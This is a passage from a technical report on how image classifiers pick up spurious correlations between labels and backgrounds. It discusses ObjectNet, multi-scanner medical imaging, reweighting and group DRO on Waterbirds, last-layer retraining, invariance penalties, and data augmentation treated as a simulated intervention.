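If a network's representations are additive and the vectors for individual values are sufficiently independent of one another, two pairings per value are provably enough to learn a classifier that gets all the other pairings right. For two properties with 100 values each, that would be 200 pairings out of 10,000. However, networks trained from scratch developed this additive structure only after seeing more than three quarters of the pairings, so little data collection could be avoided.

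Networks pretrained on large image collections came closer. Given two pairings per value, the best exceeded 90% accuracy on some properties, but none was perfect, and all improved with more pairings.

The amount of data needed also depends on whether a network must see a certain share of the pairings or a certain number. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) studies networks that generate images instead of classifying them. In tests with either 8 or 16 colours, accuracy on unseen pairings of colour and shape levelled off once each shape had occurred in about six colours on average, which is 75% of 8 but only 38% of 16. If a fixed number is enough, the number of pairings to collect grows in proportion to the number of classes, and adding backgrounds does not increase it. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from a dozen settings with simple coloured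 shapes. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) reports that accuracy on unseen combinations fell as researchers withheld more of them, whether the training set had 10,000 images or 100,000.

Network design can make up for some missing combinations. Madan and colleagues found that separate networks for object and viewpoint did much better on unseen pairings than one network with shared layers, although the shared network was as good or slightly better on familiar pairings. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero and Barbiero (2025) trained more than 5,000 models and concluded that general-purpose vision networks lack the built-in assumptions needed to handle new combinations. They report a 23% gain in accuracy from a design with 16% more parameters.

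These results are mostly good news for the experimenter with 10,000 photographs. The percentages that Uselis and colleagues report are for pairs of properties, and random assignment covers every pair, such as each class with each background or each type of weather. Only combinations of three or more properties can be missing, which matters if the properties interact. For example, fog might hide a pale animal on sand but not on grass. Uselis and colleagues suspect that handling more properties at once would be harder still, but they did not test this.

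### ObjectNet

Barbu and colleagues came closest to carrying out the experiment with ordinary photographs. For their ObjectNet dataset, workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, took 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of household object in their own homes.

A phone app offered each worker ten kinds of object, and the worker picked one that was at hand. The app then randomly selected a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), a camera angle (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 object rotations, and asked for a photograph to match. It showed the rotation by animating a box with labelled faces turning into position, then laid the box over the camera image so that the worker could line up the object with it. The researchers avoided showing example objects because these might have influenced which chair or teapot people chose. Workers matched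 the requested rotation to within about 20 degrees.

ObjectNet's four rooms, three angles and 50 rotations make 600 conditions per class, or 187,800 combinations for all 313 classes, which is close to the 200,000 calculated above. ObjectNet has about 160 photographs per class, so it covers at most 27% of these combinations. It is therefore an example of random assignment. Each class has about 40 photographs in each room, but many combinations of room, angle and rotation never occur.

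The photographs themselves were cheap. Barbu and colleagues estimate that each took about a minute and a half, and they paid workers an average of 10 dollars an hour, or about 25 cents per photograph. If they paid for all 95,824 submissions at that rate, the total was about 24,000 dollars. With the same wages and the same share of unusable pictures, the two million photographs of the full crossing would cost a little under a million dollars, but the full crossing would also require workers to control the weather, which they cannot do.

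MIT CSAIL's *Object-recognition dataset stumps the world's best vision models* reports that the researchers, most of whom worked at that laboratory, spent three years devising the dataset and building the app, then another year gathering the pictures. One of them, David Mayo, called it "incredibly tricky" to work out how to gather data while controlling for biases.

The researchers checked every image by hand and threw out about 48%. In 23% of the submissions, workers without the right object had photographed a picture of one on a screen. Another 20% came from central offices that employed many workers, so the same backgrounds would have kept recurring, and 10% had the wrong background or showed faces or other private information. (Some pictures had more than one of these faults.)

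So many rejections could bring back part of the correlation that the random draw removed. If people fail more often when asked to photograph a frying pan upside down in the bathroom than upright in the kitchen, discarding the failures leaves too many pans in kitchens, just as a picture editor's choices can link cows to pasture. Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that rejected images can skew the distribution. They also list correlations that the random draw did not remove: certain objects are easier to rotate, people tend to hold some objects in their hands, and some classes usually come in particular colours.

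Six well-known classifiers released between 2012 and 2018, all trained on ImageNet, did badly on these pictures. ImageNet contains 14 million photographs, mostly from the web, and shares 113 classes with ObjectNet. On those classes, the classifiers' accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's own test images. ResNet-152 got only 29% right. In preliminary tests, people got about 95% right.

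It is harder to tell how much of the fall came from randomising room, angle and rotation, because the two datasets also differ in their cameras and objects. Barbu and colleagues ranked the rooms for each class from best to worst, averaged these rankings over all classes and found a gap of 15% between the top and the bottom. The gap was also 15% for camera angle, and it was 20% for rotation. But ranking before averaging produces a gap even when the room makes no difference. With 40 photographs per room and a true accuracy of 29% everywhere, the highest measured accuracy among four rooms would exceed the lowest by about 15 points on average, purely by chance. This chance gap would be smaller for classes that the classifier almost always or almost never recognises, but we still can't tell from these figures how much the rooms mattered.

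The retraining experiment is better evidence that the pictures are hard for reasons beyond an unfamiliar style. When Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet images per class, accuracy rose 10 points, from 29% to 39%. The same number of images had typically raised accuracy by about 37 points on 11 other datasets. Even 64 images per class raised ObjectNet accuracy only to 50%. But the earlier layers were still those trained on ImageNet, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a network could learn if it trained on such photographs from the start.

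ObjectNet, the best-known set of interventional photographs, cannot be used to fill the gap in training data. It has no training set, and its terms forbid adjusting any model on its images, because the researchers who built it wanted a test that developers could not tune their systems to. They made a single exception, for their own experiment.

Barbu and colleagues argue that automated tools make it possible to gather controlled data at scale, and they have shown this for small, harmless objects that many people own. Boris Katz, another member of the team, is more cautious about just making the datasets larger. He told MIT CSAIL that "you can't view an object from every angle and in every context", and that training classifiers on more data brings diminishing returns.

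### The same patient on several scanners

Medical researchers can intervene on the scanner by scanning the same volunteers on several machines, or the same tissue slide on several slide scanners. The body or tissue stays almost the same, so differences between the images come mainly from the machines. Because only one variable changes, scanning every volunteer on every machine is manageable. For example, ten volunteers and five machines require 50 scans.

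Scanning ten healthy volunteers on several machines can show how the machines differ, but not how a tumour looks on each one. Tumour slides are more useful for this because they can be rescanned without harm. Scanning a hundred of them on each of five scanners would give 500 images in which disease and scanner are independent. But stains also differ between laboratories, and rescanning a slide doesn't change its stain.

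A hospital with two equivalent machines could make scanner and disease independent without scanning anyone twice, by randomly assigning each new patient to one machine. Every patient would have one scan at the usual dose, which would remove most of the ethical objection to scanning people twice and most of the cost.

Researchers can randomly assign patients to X-ray machines only if every patient could reasonably use either one. A patient too ill to leave her bed needs a portable unit, and no hospital should randomly assign her to a fixed machine on another floor. The correlation between portable units and serious illness would be among the most useful to break, but it exists for a good medical reason. Even if researchers ask healthier patients to use the portable unit, they will still lack images of the sickest patients from the fixed one.

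### Whether the web already has the missing photographs

If people have uploaded billions of photographs, some must show cows on beaches. Training a network on enough of these might make an experiment unnecessary, and recent results on ObjectNet partly support this idea.

*Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on 5.4 billion web images with their accompanying text. It classifies a picture by finding the class name that fits it best, without further training on labelled examples. The largest version got 88.2% right on the 113 ObjectNet classes shared with ImageNet and 79.0% on all 313. SigLIP 2, which was trained on 10 billion images, got 88.0% and 78.1%. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a network that learned from images without labels or captions. With a simple classifier trained on ImageNet, it was almost as accurate on ObjectNet as Bolya and colleagues'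 network. ResNet-152 got only 29%, so most of the weakness that ObjectNet exposed in 2019 has gone.

A network can succeed on web images that contain spurious correlations if it becomes much better at recognising the object. In the earlier example, the outline's factor of 4 was too small to outweigh the sand's 1/19. If the network learns to identify cows by their outlines with 99% reliability, the outline's factor rises to 99, and the odds for a clearly visible cow on sand become 99/19, or about 5 to 1 in favour of "cow". The correlation is as strong as before, and it will still mislead the network when the cow is blurred or half hidden.

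A large dataset is also not enough on its own. Bolya and colleagues' smallest network drew on the same collection of 5.4 billion images as their largest and was also trained to imitate it, but scored 71.9% on the shared classes, 16 points lower. Simple simulated interventions still helped with billions of images. When they developed their training method on 2.3 billion images, random cropping, flipping and changes in brightness and colour saturation added 2.4 points on ObjectNet.

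Many combinations also seem to be missing from the web. Uselis and colleagues counted which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, and found no examples of most pairs. Some plausible pairs, such as "melted apple" and "tiny seat", occur rarely or never. The count probably overstates the problem, since many of the missing pairs make no sense and people seldom mention everything in a picture when they caption it. For example, the caption for a photograph of a cow on a beach may just be "holiday".

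Vision-language models show signs of relying on which objects usually appear together. Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025) asked such models which objects several scenes shared in *What's in Common?*. The models named absent objects more often when the scenes contained similar objects, which the researchers think may reflect co-occurrence in the training data.

A high score on ObjectNet is weak evidence of how well a network will perform in other environments. ObjectNet tests household objects in four kinds of room, and web photographs of such scenes are plentiful. Chest X-rays labelled with both the diagnosis and the make of scanner are much scarcer online, and no collection includes images from a scanner that hasn't been built yet. ObjectNet's images have also been online for years, so some could be in the training data of newer networks. Barbu and colleagues anticipated this and put a one-pixel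 red border around every image to make copies easier to trace.

When the missing images already exist on the web, retrieving them can be an alternative to generating them. Yuan and colleagues compared generated images with real images retrieved from the generator's training data, and in several cases the retrieved images were competitive as additional training data.

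## When reweighting existing images can replace new ones

A researcher whose training set already contains a few cows on sand may not need more of them, because she can count the ones she has more heavily. She gives each image the weight

$$w(Y,E)=\frac{P(Y)\,P(E)}{P(Y,E)}$$

and minimises the weighted average of the losses instead of the plain one. The denominator is how often the label and the environment occur together in the data, and the numerator is how often they would if they were independent. Images from rare pairings therefore get weights above 1, and images from common pairings get weights below 1.

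The observed data follow $P(Y,E)\,P(X\mid Y,E)$. Multiplying by the weight gives

$$P(Y)\,P(E)\,P(X\mid Y,E).$$

In the cow and camel graph, where $P(Y\mid do(E))=P(Y)$, she would get the same result by drawing a ground at random for every animal, with each ground as common as before. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) shows that the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on such interventional data. It also proves that the best classifier for these data uses only the label features, provided the image shows those features completely.

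### The weights for Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. They counted seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird is on its usual background. The standard test for reweighting methods was therefore made by image editing, and its makers could have produced as many waterbirds on land as they liked, but they kept the number small to create the problem that the methods are tested on.

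*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) lists the size of each group, and the weights can be calculated from these counts.

| Group | Images | Weight | Images × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 2,729 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.2 | 953 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.7 | 825 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 288 |

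For example, of the 4,795 images, 1,113 show waterbirds, 3,554 show land, and 56 show both, so each image of a waterbird on land gets a weight of (1,113 × 3,554)/(4,795 × 56) = 14.7. Weighting changes the share of waterbirds from 1.6% of the images on land and 85% of those on water to 23% of both, so the background no longer gives any information about the type of bird.

The price is a noisier estimate, because a few images now have a large influence on the average. The effective sample size measures this:

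$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx 1{,}190.$$

The weighted average of the 4,795 losses is about as noisy as a plain average of 1,190. The waterbirds are affected most. The same formula applied to them alone gives an effective sample size of about 101 out of 1,113, because 56 pictures carry 74% of their total weight. If those 56 include an unusual number of gulls, the classifier will learn too much about gulls.

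If only one image of a waterbird on land were left in the training set, that image's weight would be 781 and the effective sample size of the whole set would fall to about 36. If none were left, $P(Y,E)$ would be zero for that group and the weight would be undefined. Weighting therefore requires overlap, meaning at least one image in every group.

A program that computes the weights may give no warning when overlap fails, because the undefined weight would apply only to images the dataset doesn't contain. Summing the weights reveals the failure. Without the 56 images of waterbirds on land, the weights of the remaining images would add up to 84% of their number. The missing 16% is the share that waterbirds on land should have had.

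### What else the weights require

Reweighting requires knowing the environment of each image. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) loosens this requirement by writing the same weight as $P(Y)/P(Y\mid E)$. A model can estimate the denominator by learning to predict the label from the environment alone, so the environment doesn't have to be a discrete category. For chest X-rays, the paper uses the parts of the image outside the lungs, which may contain clues to the hospital even if nobody recorded its name.

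The images in a rare group also have to resemble the ones an experiment would have produced. In the invented table of 1,000 cow and camel photographs, half of the cows on sand are Swiss, but 90% of all cows are. Giving more weight to the existing cows on sand leaves that group half Swiss, whereas moving randomly chosen cows onto sand would produce a group that is 90% Swiss. If the two countries keep different breeds, the reweighted images will show the wrong mix of breeds. The weights are exact only if the country affects the picture through the animal and the ground alone, as the graph assumes.

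Even making the label and environment fully independent may not be enough to produce a predictor that works when their correlation changes. Some visible properties depend on both at once, such as how strongly an animal stands out from the ground. Puli and colleagues give a numerical example with two noisy measurements, one of the label minus the environment and the other of the label plus the environment. A predictor fitted to randomised data can still weight these measurements in a way that fails badly once the correlation changes. Adding them cancels the environment and leaves a safe feature. Their method therefore also penalises a representation if knowing the environment would still improve the prediction of the label. A real experiment would need the same precaution, because randomisation does not remove the problem.

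### Training on the worst group's loss

Reweighting has no effect on a network that fits every training image perfectly, because multiplying a loss of zero by any weight still gives zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined reweighting with a penalty against memorising and stopped training early. They drew images from the four groups equally often, which breaks the correlation between bird type and background and also raises the share of waterbirds to half. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% with empirical risk minimisation (ERM) to 88.0%.

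Their own method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of images in group $g$. The weights change during training:

1. Every group starts with the same weight.
2. The program draws an image and computes its loss.
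3. It raises the weight of that image's group, by more if the loss is high, and rescales all the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. It adjusts the network to reduce the loss on that image, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

A group that the network classifies poorly gets more weight in training until it catches up with the others. This method reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which few blond people are men, it classified hair colour correctly for 88.9% of the worst group, compared with 83.3% for equal sampling and 47.8% for ERM.

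The method still has only 56 pictures from which to learn about waterbirds on land. In a version with a strong penalty, accuracy on the worst group was 97.5% in training but 84.6% in the test. Sagawa and colleagues narrowed the gap by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant chosen by tuning. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives the small group more weight. Test accuracy on the worst group rose to 90.5%. But an empty group has no average loss, so the method takes the maximum over the other groups. If both groups of counterexample images are empty, a classifier that uses only the background can have a loss close to zero in every remaining group.

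### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, replace only the last layer of a classifier trained with ERM. This layer computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. They fit the new layer on a small balanced set, using every image from the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others. They do this ten times with different random selections and average the results. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, and average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

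Reweighting works because the network has already learned to recognise the birds but gives the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds without any counterexample images. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% when the same birds appeared on a plain grey background.

The method still needs counterexample images, but only in the second stage. The balanced set comes from the validation data, which researchers normally use for tuning. In Waterbirds, half of the validation waterbirds are on land. There are well over a hundred of these images, more than in the training set. Fitting the new layer on balanced training images instead gave 90.2%.

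Much of the network's ability to recognise birds also came from pretraining on ImageNet, before it was trained on Waterbirds. Without that pretraining, retraining the last layer reached only 53.9%. An ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% with a new last layer. ImageNet pretraining may help less with medical images that look nothing like web photographs.

In an experiment with coloured digits, a small network without pretraining learned to sort digits into five classes, each with its own colour. When 95% of the training digits had their class's colour, a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%. When all of them did, accuracy rose from 0% to 77.3%, well short of the 94.5% that a network reached on data without the correlation. The network therefore seems to learn weaker features when the correlation is perfect. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features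 for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) points out that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer, and reports better worst-group accuracy when the new classifier can use features from every layer.

### Penalties for invariance

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), introduced by Arjovsky and colleagues, uses images from several sources, such as countries or hospitals. It needs to know which source each image came from, but not what ground the image shows. (Papers on IRM call these sources "environments", a different sense of the word from the one used in this report.) The network has to find features for which the same final classifier is best in every source. Training penalises the network more the further it is from that goal.

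In the two training sets of Colored MNIST, colour matches the label for 80% and 90% of the digits. A classifier that uses colour should be 80% confident in the first set and 90% confident in the second, so no single colour-based classifier is best in both. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both sets, so the same shape-based classifier is best in both. The penalty therefore favours shape, although colour predicts the label better in training.

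If colour matched the label for 85% of the digits in each set, the same colour classifier would be best in both. The penalty would be zero, and training would produce a classifier that relies on colour, because 85% accuracy is higher than 75%. Puli and colleagues point out more generally that a single distribution has only one relationship between label and image, so we can't tell from it which part of that relationship is liable to change.

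IRM therefore depends on counterexample images too. If no source has any, the correlation is perfect in all of them and doesn't vary. Even variation between sources doesn't guarantee that IRM will succeed, as its poor result in the comparison by Kaur and colleagues shows.

Another type of penalty makes the network's internal features look alike on every background. On unweighted Waterbirds, this makes the birds harder to recognise. Waterbirds appear in 85% of the pictures on water but only 1.6% of those on land, so features that identify birds correctly have to differ between the backgrounds. Makar and colleagues therefore combine the penalty with the weights, which make waterbirds equally common on both backgrounds and so remove this conflict. The penalty also reduces the noise that the weights introduce.

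### Comparisons from 2026

Roder and Schweighofer compared several of these methods using the same pretrained network. They used Waterbirds, *Spawrious* (a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds), and their own synthetic pictures of four types of vehicle. In the "one-to-one" version of *Spawrious*, 90% of each breed's training images have a background typical of that breed, and the rest have a background that all four breeds share. In the "many-to-many" version, the breeds are split into two pairs. Both breeds in a pair appear on the same two backgrounds in training, and the test images swap the backgrounds between the pairs. The vehicle data follow the many-to-many design.

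| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | Group DRO | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 82.2 | 90.7 |
| Dogs, one-to-one, easy | 89.1 | 91.9 | 89.6 |
| Dogs, one-to-one, medium | 34.5 | 54.9 | 45.2 |
| Dogs, one-to-one, hard | 71.7 | 80.1 | 64.5 |
| Dogs, many-to-many, easy | 81.1 | 77.6 | 75.8 |
| Dogs, many-to-many, medium | 50.7 | 47.3 | 49.8 |
| Dogs, many-to-many, hard | 51.3 | 47.1 | 39.1 |
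| Vehicles, many-to-many | 9.5 | 4.8 | 9.2 |

The figures are averages over five runs, or three for the vehicles. Group DRO beats ERM wherever every class has some training images that break the correlation. In the many-to-many tests, neither method beats ERM, though some of the differences are within the variation between runs. Roder and Schweighofer were testing their own rival method, and their comparison doesn't include IRM.

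Roder and Schweighofer's 82.2% for group DRO on Waterbirds is well below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reported. Part of the difference probably comes from how they chose when to stop training. Sagawa and colleagues stopped where worst-group accuracy on the validation set was highest, whereas Roder and Schweighofer used ordinary validation accuracy. In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), who also propose a competing method, list 89.9% for group DRO and 73.2% for ERM. Their 92.9% for last-layer retraining matches the 2022 result, including the margin of error, so they probably copied it, and it shouldn't count as a replication.

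A method can also depend on counterexample images through tuning. Just Train Twice trains one network, then trains a second that gives more weight to the images the first got wrong, so it needs no group labels for the training images. Luo and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 81.1% when the validation images have group labels and 40.6% when they don't, which is below the 44.6% they list for ERM.

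### When a group is empty

Reweighting or retraining the last layer is a sensible first step when a researcher has recorded the environment and has a few hundred images in every group. Both methods need little compute and use only real images. They can still help when the smallest group has only a few dozen images, as they do on Waterbirds, but the result then depends heavily on which images are in that group.

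These methods don't help if a group has no images in either the training or the validation data, and they fail on Waterbirds once its counterexample images are removed. A hospital that has scanned all of its tumour patients on one machine and all of its healthy patients on another has no images of the missing combinations to upweight, so it needs new scans or simulated ones.

A simulation has to add something that the existing images lack. As an alternative to weights, Puli and colleagues offer a generative model that learns $P(X\mid Y,E)$, the distribution of images for each pairing of label and environment. They then draw labels and environments independently, each value as often as in the training data, and generate an image for every draw. But their theory assumes that every pairing can occur, and a model trained without any images of tumours from the second machine can only extrapolate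 to them. A simulation can also add an assumption about how images arise, for example that a bird looks the same whatever is behind it. Kirichenko and colleagues relied on this assumption when they retrained the last layer of an ImageNet classifier on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. This made the classifier less dependent on the background without new photographs of those objects in those places.

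## When transforming an image is equivalent to changing the scene

Rotating a photograph by ten degrees on a computer gives nearly the same picture as tilting the camera by ten degrees before taking it, so a researcher who has no tilted photographs can make them this way. Changing the green pixels in a picture of a cow to beige is a less certain substitute for photographing the cow in a desert. Both are examples of data augmentation, which means adding altered or generated copies of images to the training data. Ilse and colleagues worked out a condition under which augmentation has the same effect on the data as an intervention, and named it intervention-augmentation equivariance.

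### Two routes to the same picture

In the structural equations, the finished image is $X := r(H_E, H_Y)$, where $r$ stands for everything that turns the visible properties of a scene into pixels, such as the lens and the sensor. The condition is

$$\mathrm{aug}\big(r(H_E,H_Y)\big)=r\big(do(H_E),\,H_Y\big).$$

On the left, someone takes the picture and a program then alters it at random. On the right, someone alters the environment features at random before taking the picture. The condition holds if every change the program can make to the image corresponds to a change in the scene that leaves the label features alone.

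```
  scene            --- do(H_E) --->   altered scene
    |                                       |
  take picture                         take picture
    v                                       v
  picture          ----- aug ----->   altered picture
```

An experiment changes the scene and then takes an image of it. The simulation instead transforms an image of the unchanged scene. If both produce the same image, the transformed images follow the interventional distribution, and their original labels are still correct.

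For example, a sheet of paper with a handwritten 7 might lie on a scanner at an angle of 30 degrees. The tilt is the environment feature, and the shape of the strokes is the label feature. If the random draw is 50 degrees, someone running the experiment turns the sheet by 50 degrees and scans it. In the simulation, someone scans the sheet as it lies, and a program rotates the file by 50 degrees. Both produce a 7 tilted by 80 degrees. The two pictures won't match pixel for pixel, because the program has to fill in the corners and interpolate between the original pixels, which blurs the strokes slightly, but this hardly matters for recognising digits.

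Hue is a colour's angle on the colour wheel, with red at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240. Someone who wants a green 7 instead of a red one can write it in green ink or add 120 degrees to the hue of every pixel in a picture of the red one. The strokes keep their shape either way. A black background stays black because black has no hue to shift.

In a photograph of a brown cow on green grass, a hue shift of 60 degrees that turns the grass yellowish brown also turns the cow a dull pink. Spreading sand around the cow would leave her brown, so the hue shift is equivalent to changing the ground and dyeing the cow. This does little harm if the classifier can tell cows from camels by their outlines, but it destroys label features if the task is to tell breeds apart by their coats. Hue shifts also cannot simulate some environments, such as snow in place of grass, because white and grey have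 no hue.

The right transformation depends on how the environment affects the image. In slides on their method, Ilse and colleagues apply the graph to microscope images of tissue. The hospital is the environment, its location is the confounder, colour is the environment feature, and the form of the tissue is the label feature. Laboratories commonly stain tissue with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin, whose strengths can vary separately, so a single hue shift across the image imitates the variation poorly. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) instead varies the colours in terms of the two dyes, which is closer to what happens in a laboratory.

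### Rotations, groups and the digits 6 and 9

Many common transformations form a group, which is a set where applying one transformation after another gives a member of the set, and every transformation can be undone by another in the set. Rotations in the plane form the group SO(2), and so do hue shifts, because hue is an angle. The six ways of reordering an image's red, green and blue channels form the group $S_3$.

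Write $g\cdot x$ for the result of applying the transformation $g$ to $x$. Ilse and colleagues show that equivariance follows from two assumptions. One is about how the picture is made: transforming the finished image has the same effect as transforming all the visible properties that went into it. The other is that the transformation does nothing to the label features, so that $g\cdot h_Y=h_Y$. Then

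$$g\cdot r(h_E,h_Y)=r(g\cdot h_E,\;g\cdot h_Y)=r(g\cdot h_E,\;h_Y).$$

The left side is the augmented image, and the right side is the image after an intervention on the environment features alone.

Turning a 6 upside down breaks the assumption about label features, because the result looks like a 9. The image keeps its old label, so the training set contains apparent nines labelled "6". According to *Rotation Equivariance and Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), the two digits are often indistinguishable under rotation, depending on the handwriting, and perfect accuracy on rotated digits is probably unattainable. *Rotation and Translation Invariant Representation Learning with Implicit Neural Representations* (2023) tested two methods that cluster digits regardless of rotation. The methods did poorly on sixes and nines, and both became more accurate without the nines.

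The damage to accuracy is limited. Sixes and nines make up about a fifth of the usual digit dataset. If every upside-down 6 looked exactly like a 9, a classifier trained on rotations around the full circle would have to guess between them, and its accuracy could not exceed about 90%. Ilse and colleagues got 95.9% with such rotations, so many 6s and 9s must still be distinguishable by how they are written, perhaps because people often give the 9 a straight stem.

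Rotating digits around the full circle hides their starting angle but confuses sixes with nines. A researcher could avoid this confusion by rotating digits by at most 45 degrees either way, but that leaves the starting angle partly visible. These limited rotations also don't form a group, since two in a row can add up to 90 degrees, which is over the limit.

Network designers face the same choice when they build rotation into the network itself. *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data* (2021) tests networks on a dataset made only of rotated sixes, where the right answer depends on how far the digit has turned. Networks designed to treat all rotations alike could not solve the task, but networks that could learn how much rotation to disregard did. *RECON* (2025) groups images by features that rotation doesn't change, then learns each group's usual orientation separately, which lets it tell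 sixes from nines.

### Weakening a feature or removing it

Even exact equivariance guarantees only that the altered images match some intervention on the environment features. A linear example shows that this intervention may leave part of the correlation in place.

Let $H_E$ be a single number with variance 1 and covariance 1 with $Y$. The least-squares coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $H_E$ is the covariance divided by the variance, which is 1. Now add noise $\xi$ drawn uniformly between −10 and 10. Its variance is $20^2/12 = 33.3$. The noise has nothing to do with $Y$, so the covariance stays at 1 and the coefficient becomes

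$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(H_E+\xi,\,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(H_E+\xi)}=\frac{1}{1+33.3}\approx 0.03.$$

If the program had replaced $H_E$ with $\xi$ instead of adding it, the covariance and the coefficient would both be exactly zero.

Adding noise to a number on a line weakens the link without removing it, because high sums still come from high values slightly more often than from low ones. A random rotation drawn from the full circle removes the link because angles wrap around.

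The effect of the noise also depends on whether the program draws it once for each image or separately for each pixel. Suppose 100 pixels show the same value of $H_E$, and each gets its own draw from the range −10 to 10. A network can average the pixels, which reduces the noise variance from 33.3 to 0.33 and brings the coefficient for the average back up to 0.75. Pixel noise that makes a picture look badly damaged can therefore leave the colour of the ground easy to read. Averaging does not remove a single random hue shift applied to the whole image.

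When a label feature is also present, the noise changes which feature a model relies on. Suppose $Y$ has variance 1 and, in the training data, $H_E$ equals $Y$ while $H_Y$ is a copy of $Y$ with error variance 0.25. In the test data, $H_E$ has the same variance but is unrelated to $Y$, and there is no added noise.

| Noise added during training to | Weight on $H_E$ | Weight on $H_Y$ | Mean squared error in the test |
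|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| $H_E$ | 0.006 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| $H_Y$ | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Both features | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

Adding noise to $H_E$ alone lowers the error to 0.20, the same to two decimals as a model would get using only $H_Y$. So noise doesn't have to remove the link completely, as long as the model has a better feature to use instead.

Ilse and colleagues ran a larger experiment of this kind with simulated data. The confounder, environment, label, environment features and label features were each five numbers, linked by random linear equations with a little noise. The task was to predict the sum of the five label values from the ten features. During training, the researchers added noise from the same range, −10 to 10, to some of the features. In the test, the environment no longer depended on the confounder. They repeated each setting 50 times.

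When Ilse and colleagues disturbed all five environment features, the error fell to that of a model that saw only the label features. Disturbing label features as well increased the error, but it stayed below that of empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on all ten features as long as they disturbed at least three environment features. They call this perhaps their most surprising result and take it as evidence that an imperfect choice of augmentation can still be worthwhile.

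The bottom row of the table above suggests a less encouraging explanation. With heavy noise on both features, the model hardly uses either and predicts something close to the average. Always predicting the average gives an error of 1.00, half that of a model that relies on a broken link. A model may therefore beat ERM under these conditions without learning much about how to predict the label.

### Selecting transformations automatically

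Someone has to decide which transformations to use, and the hidden environment features can't be inspected directly. Ilse and colleagues propose choosing the transformation that makes it hardest to recognise where an image came from. Their algorithm needs training images from several sources, such as hospitals or drawing styles, with the source recorded for each image. (They call the sources domains.) It works as follows:

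1. Divide the images into a training set and a validation set.
2. Apply one transformation at random to the training images, and train a classifier to predict the source of each image.
3. Measure how often this classifier is right on the validation images.
4. Repeat for every transformation on the list, averaging over five runs for each.
5. Keep the transformation with the lowest accuracy, along with any others within its standard error.

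The researchers then trained the actual classifier by ERM on images altered with the selected transformations. They considered changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, as well as rotation, shifting, scaling, shearing and two kinds of flip. They tested each separately, assuming the transformations don't influence one another.

They tried the method on three benchmarks. The first is a set of digits rotated by 0, 30, 60 or 90 degrees, with three angles used for training and the fourth for testing. The second is Colored MNIST. The third, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes, such as dogs, houses and guitars, and again one style is held out for testing. The figures below first appeared in 2020 and are unchanged in the 2021 published version.

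| Accuracy on the unseen source (%) | ERM | Best rival method | Selected transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 85.7 | 88.3 | 95.9 |
| Colored MNIST | 17.1 | 68.7 | 74.1 |
| PACS | 67.1 | 73.4 | 74.9 |

For the rotated digits, the algorithm selected rotation. Most of the gain came at the ends of the range of angles, where accuracy rose from 75.4% to 96.1% on upright digits and from 79.6% to 95.9% on digits rotated by 90 degrees. At 30 and 60 degrees, which lie between training angles, ERM already scored above 93%.

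This is a favourable test for the method because the dataset's makers created the different environments by rotating image files, so a program that rotates them again reproduces the cause of the difference almost perfectly. The same is true of colour in Colored MNIST. The differences between old and new hospitals or landscapes don't come from a program, so image transformations may not reproduce them as closely.

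For the coloured digits, the algorithm selected changes of hue and shifting. With these transformations, accuracy was 74.1%, close to the 75% limit for rules based on shape. Invariant risk minimisation reached 66.9% and a related method reached 68.7%, even though researchers had tuned both methods, but not the selection algorithm, on images from the test set.

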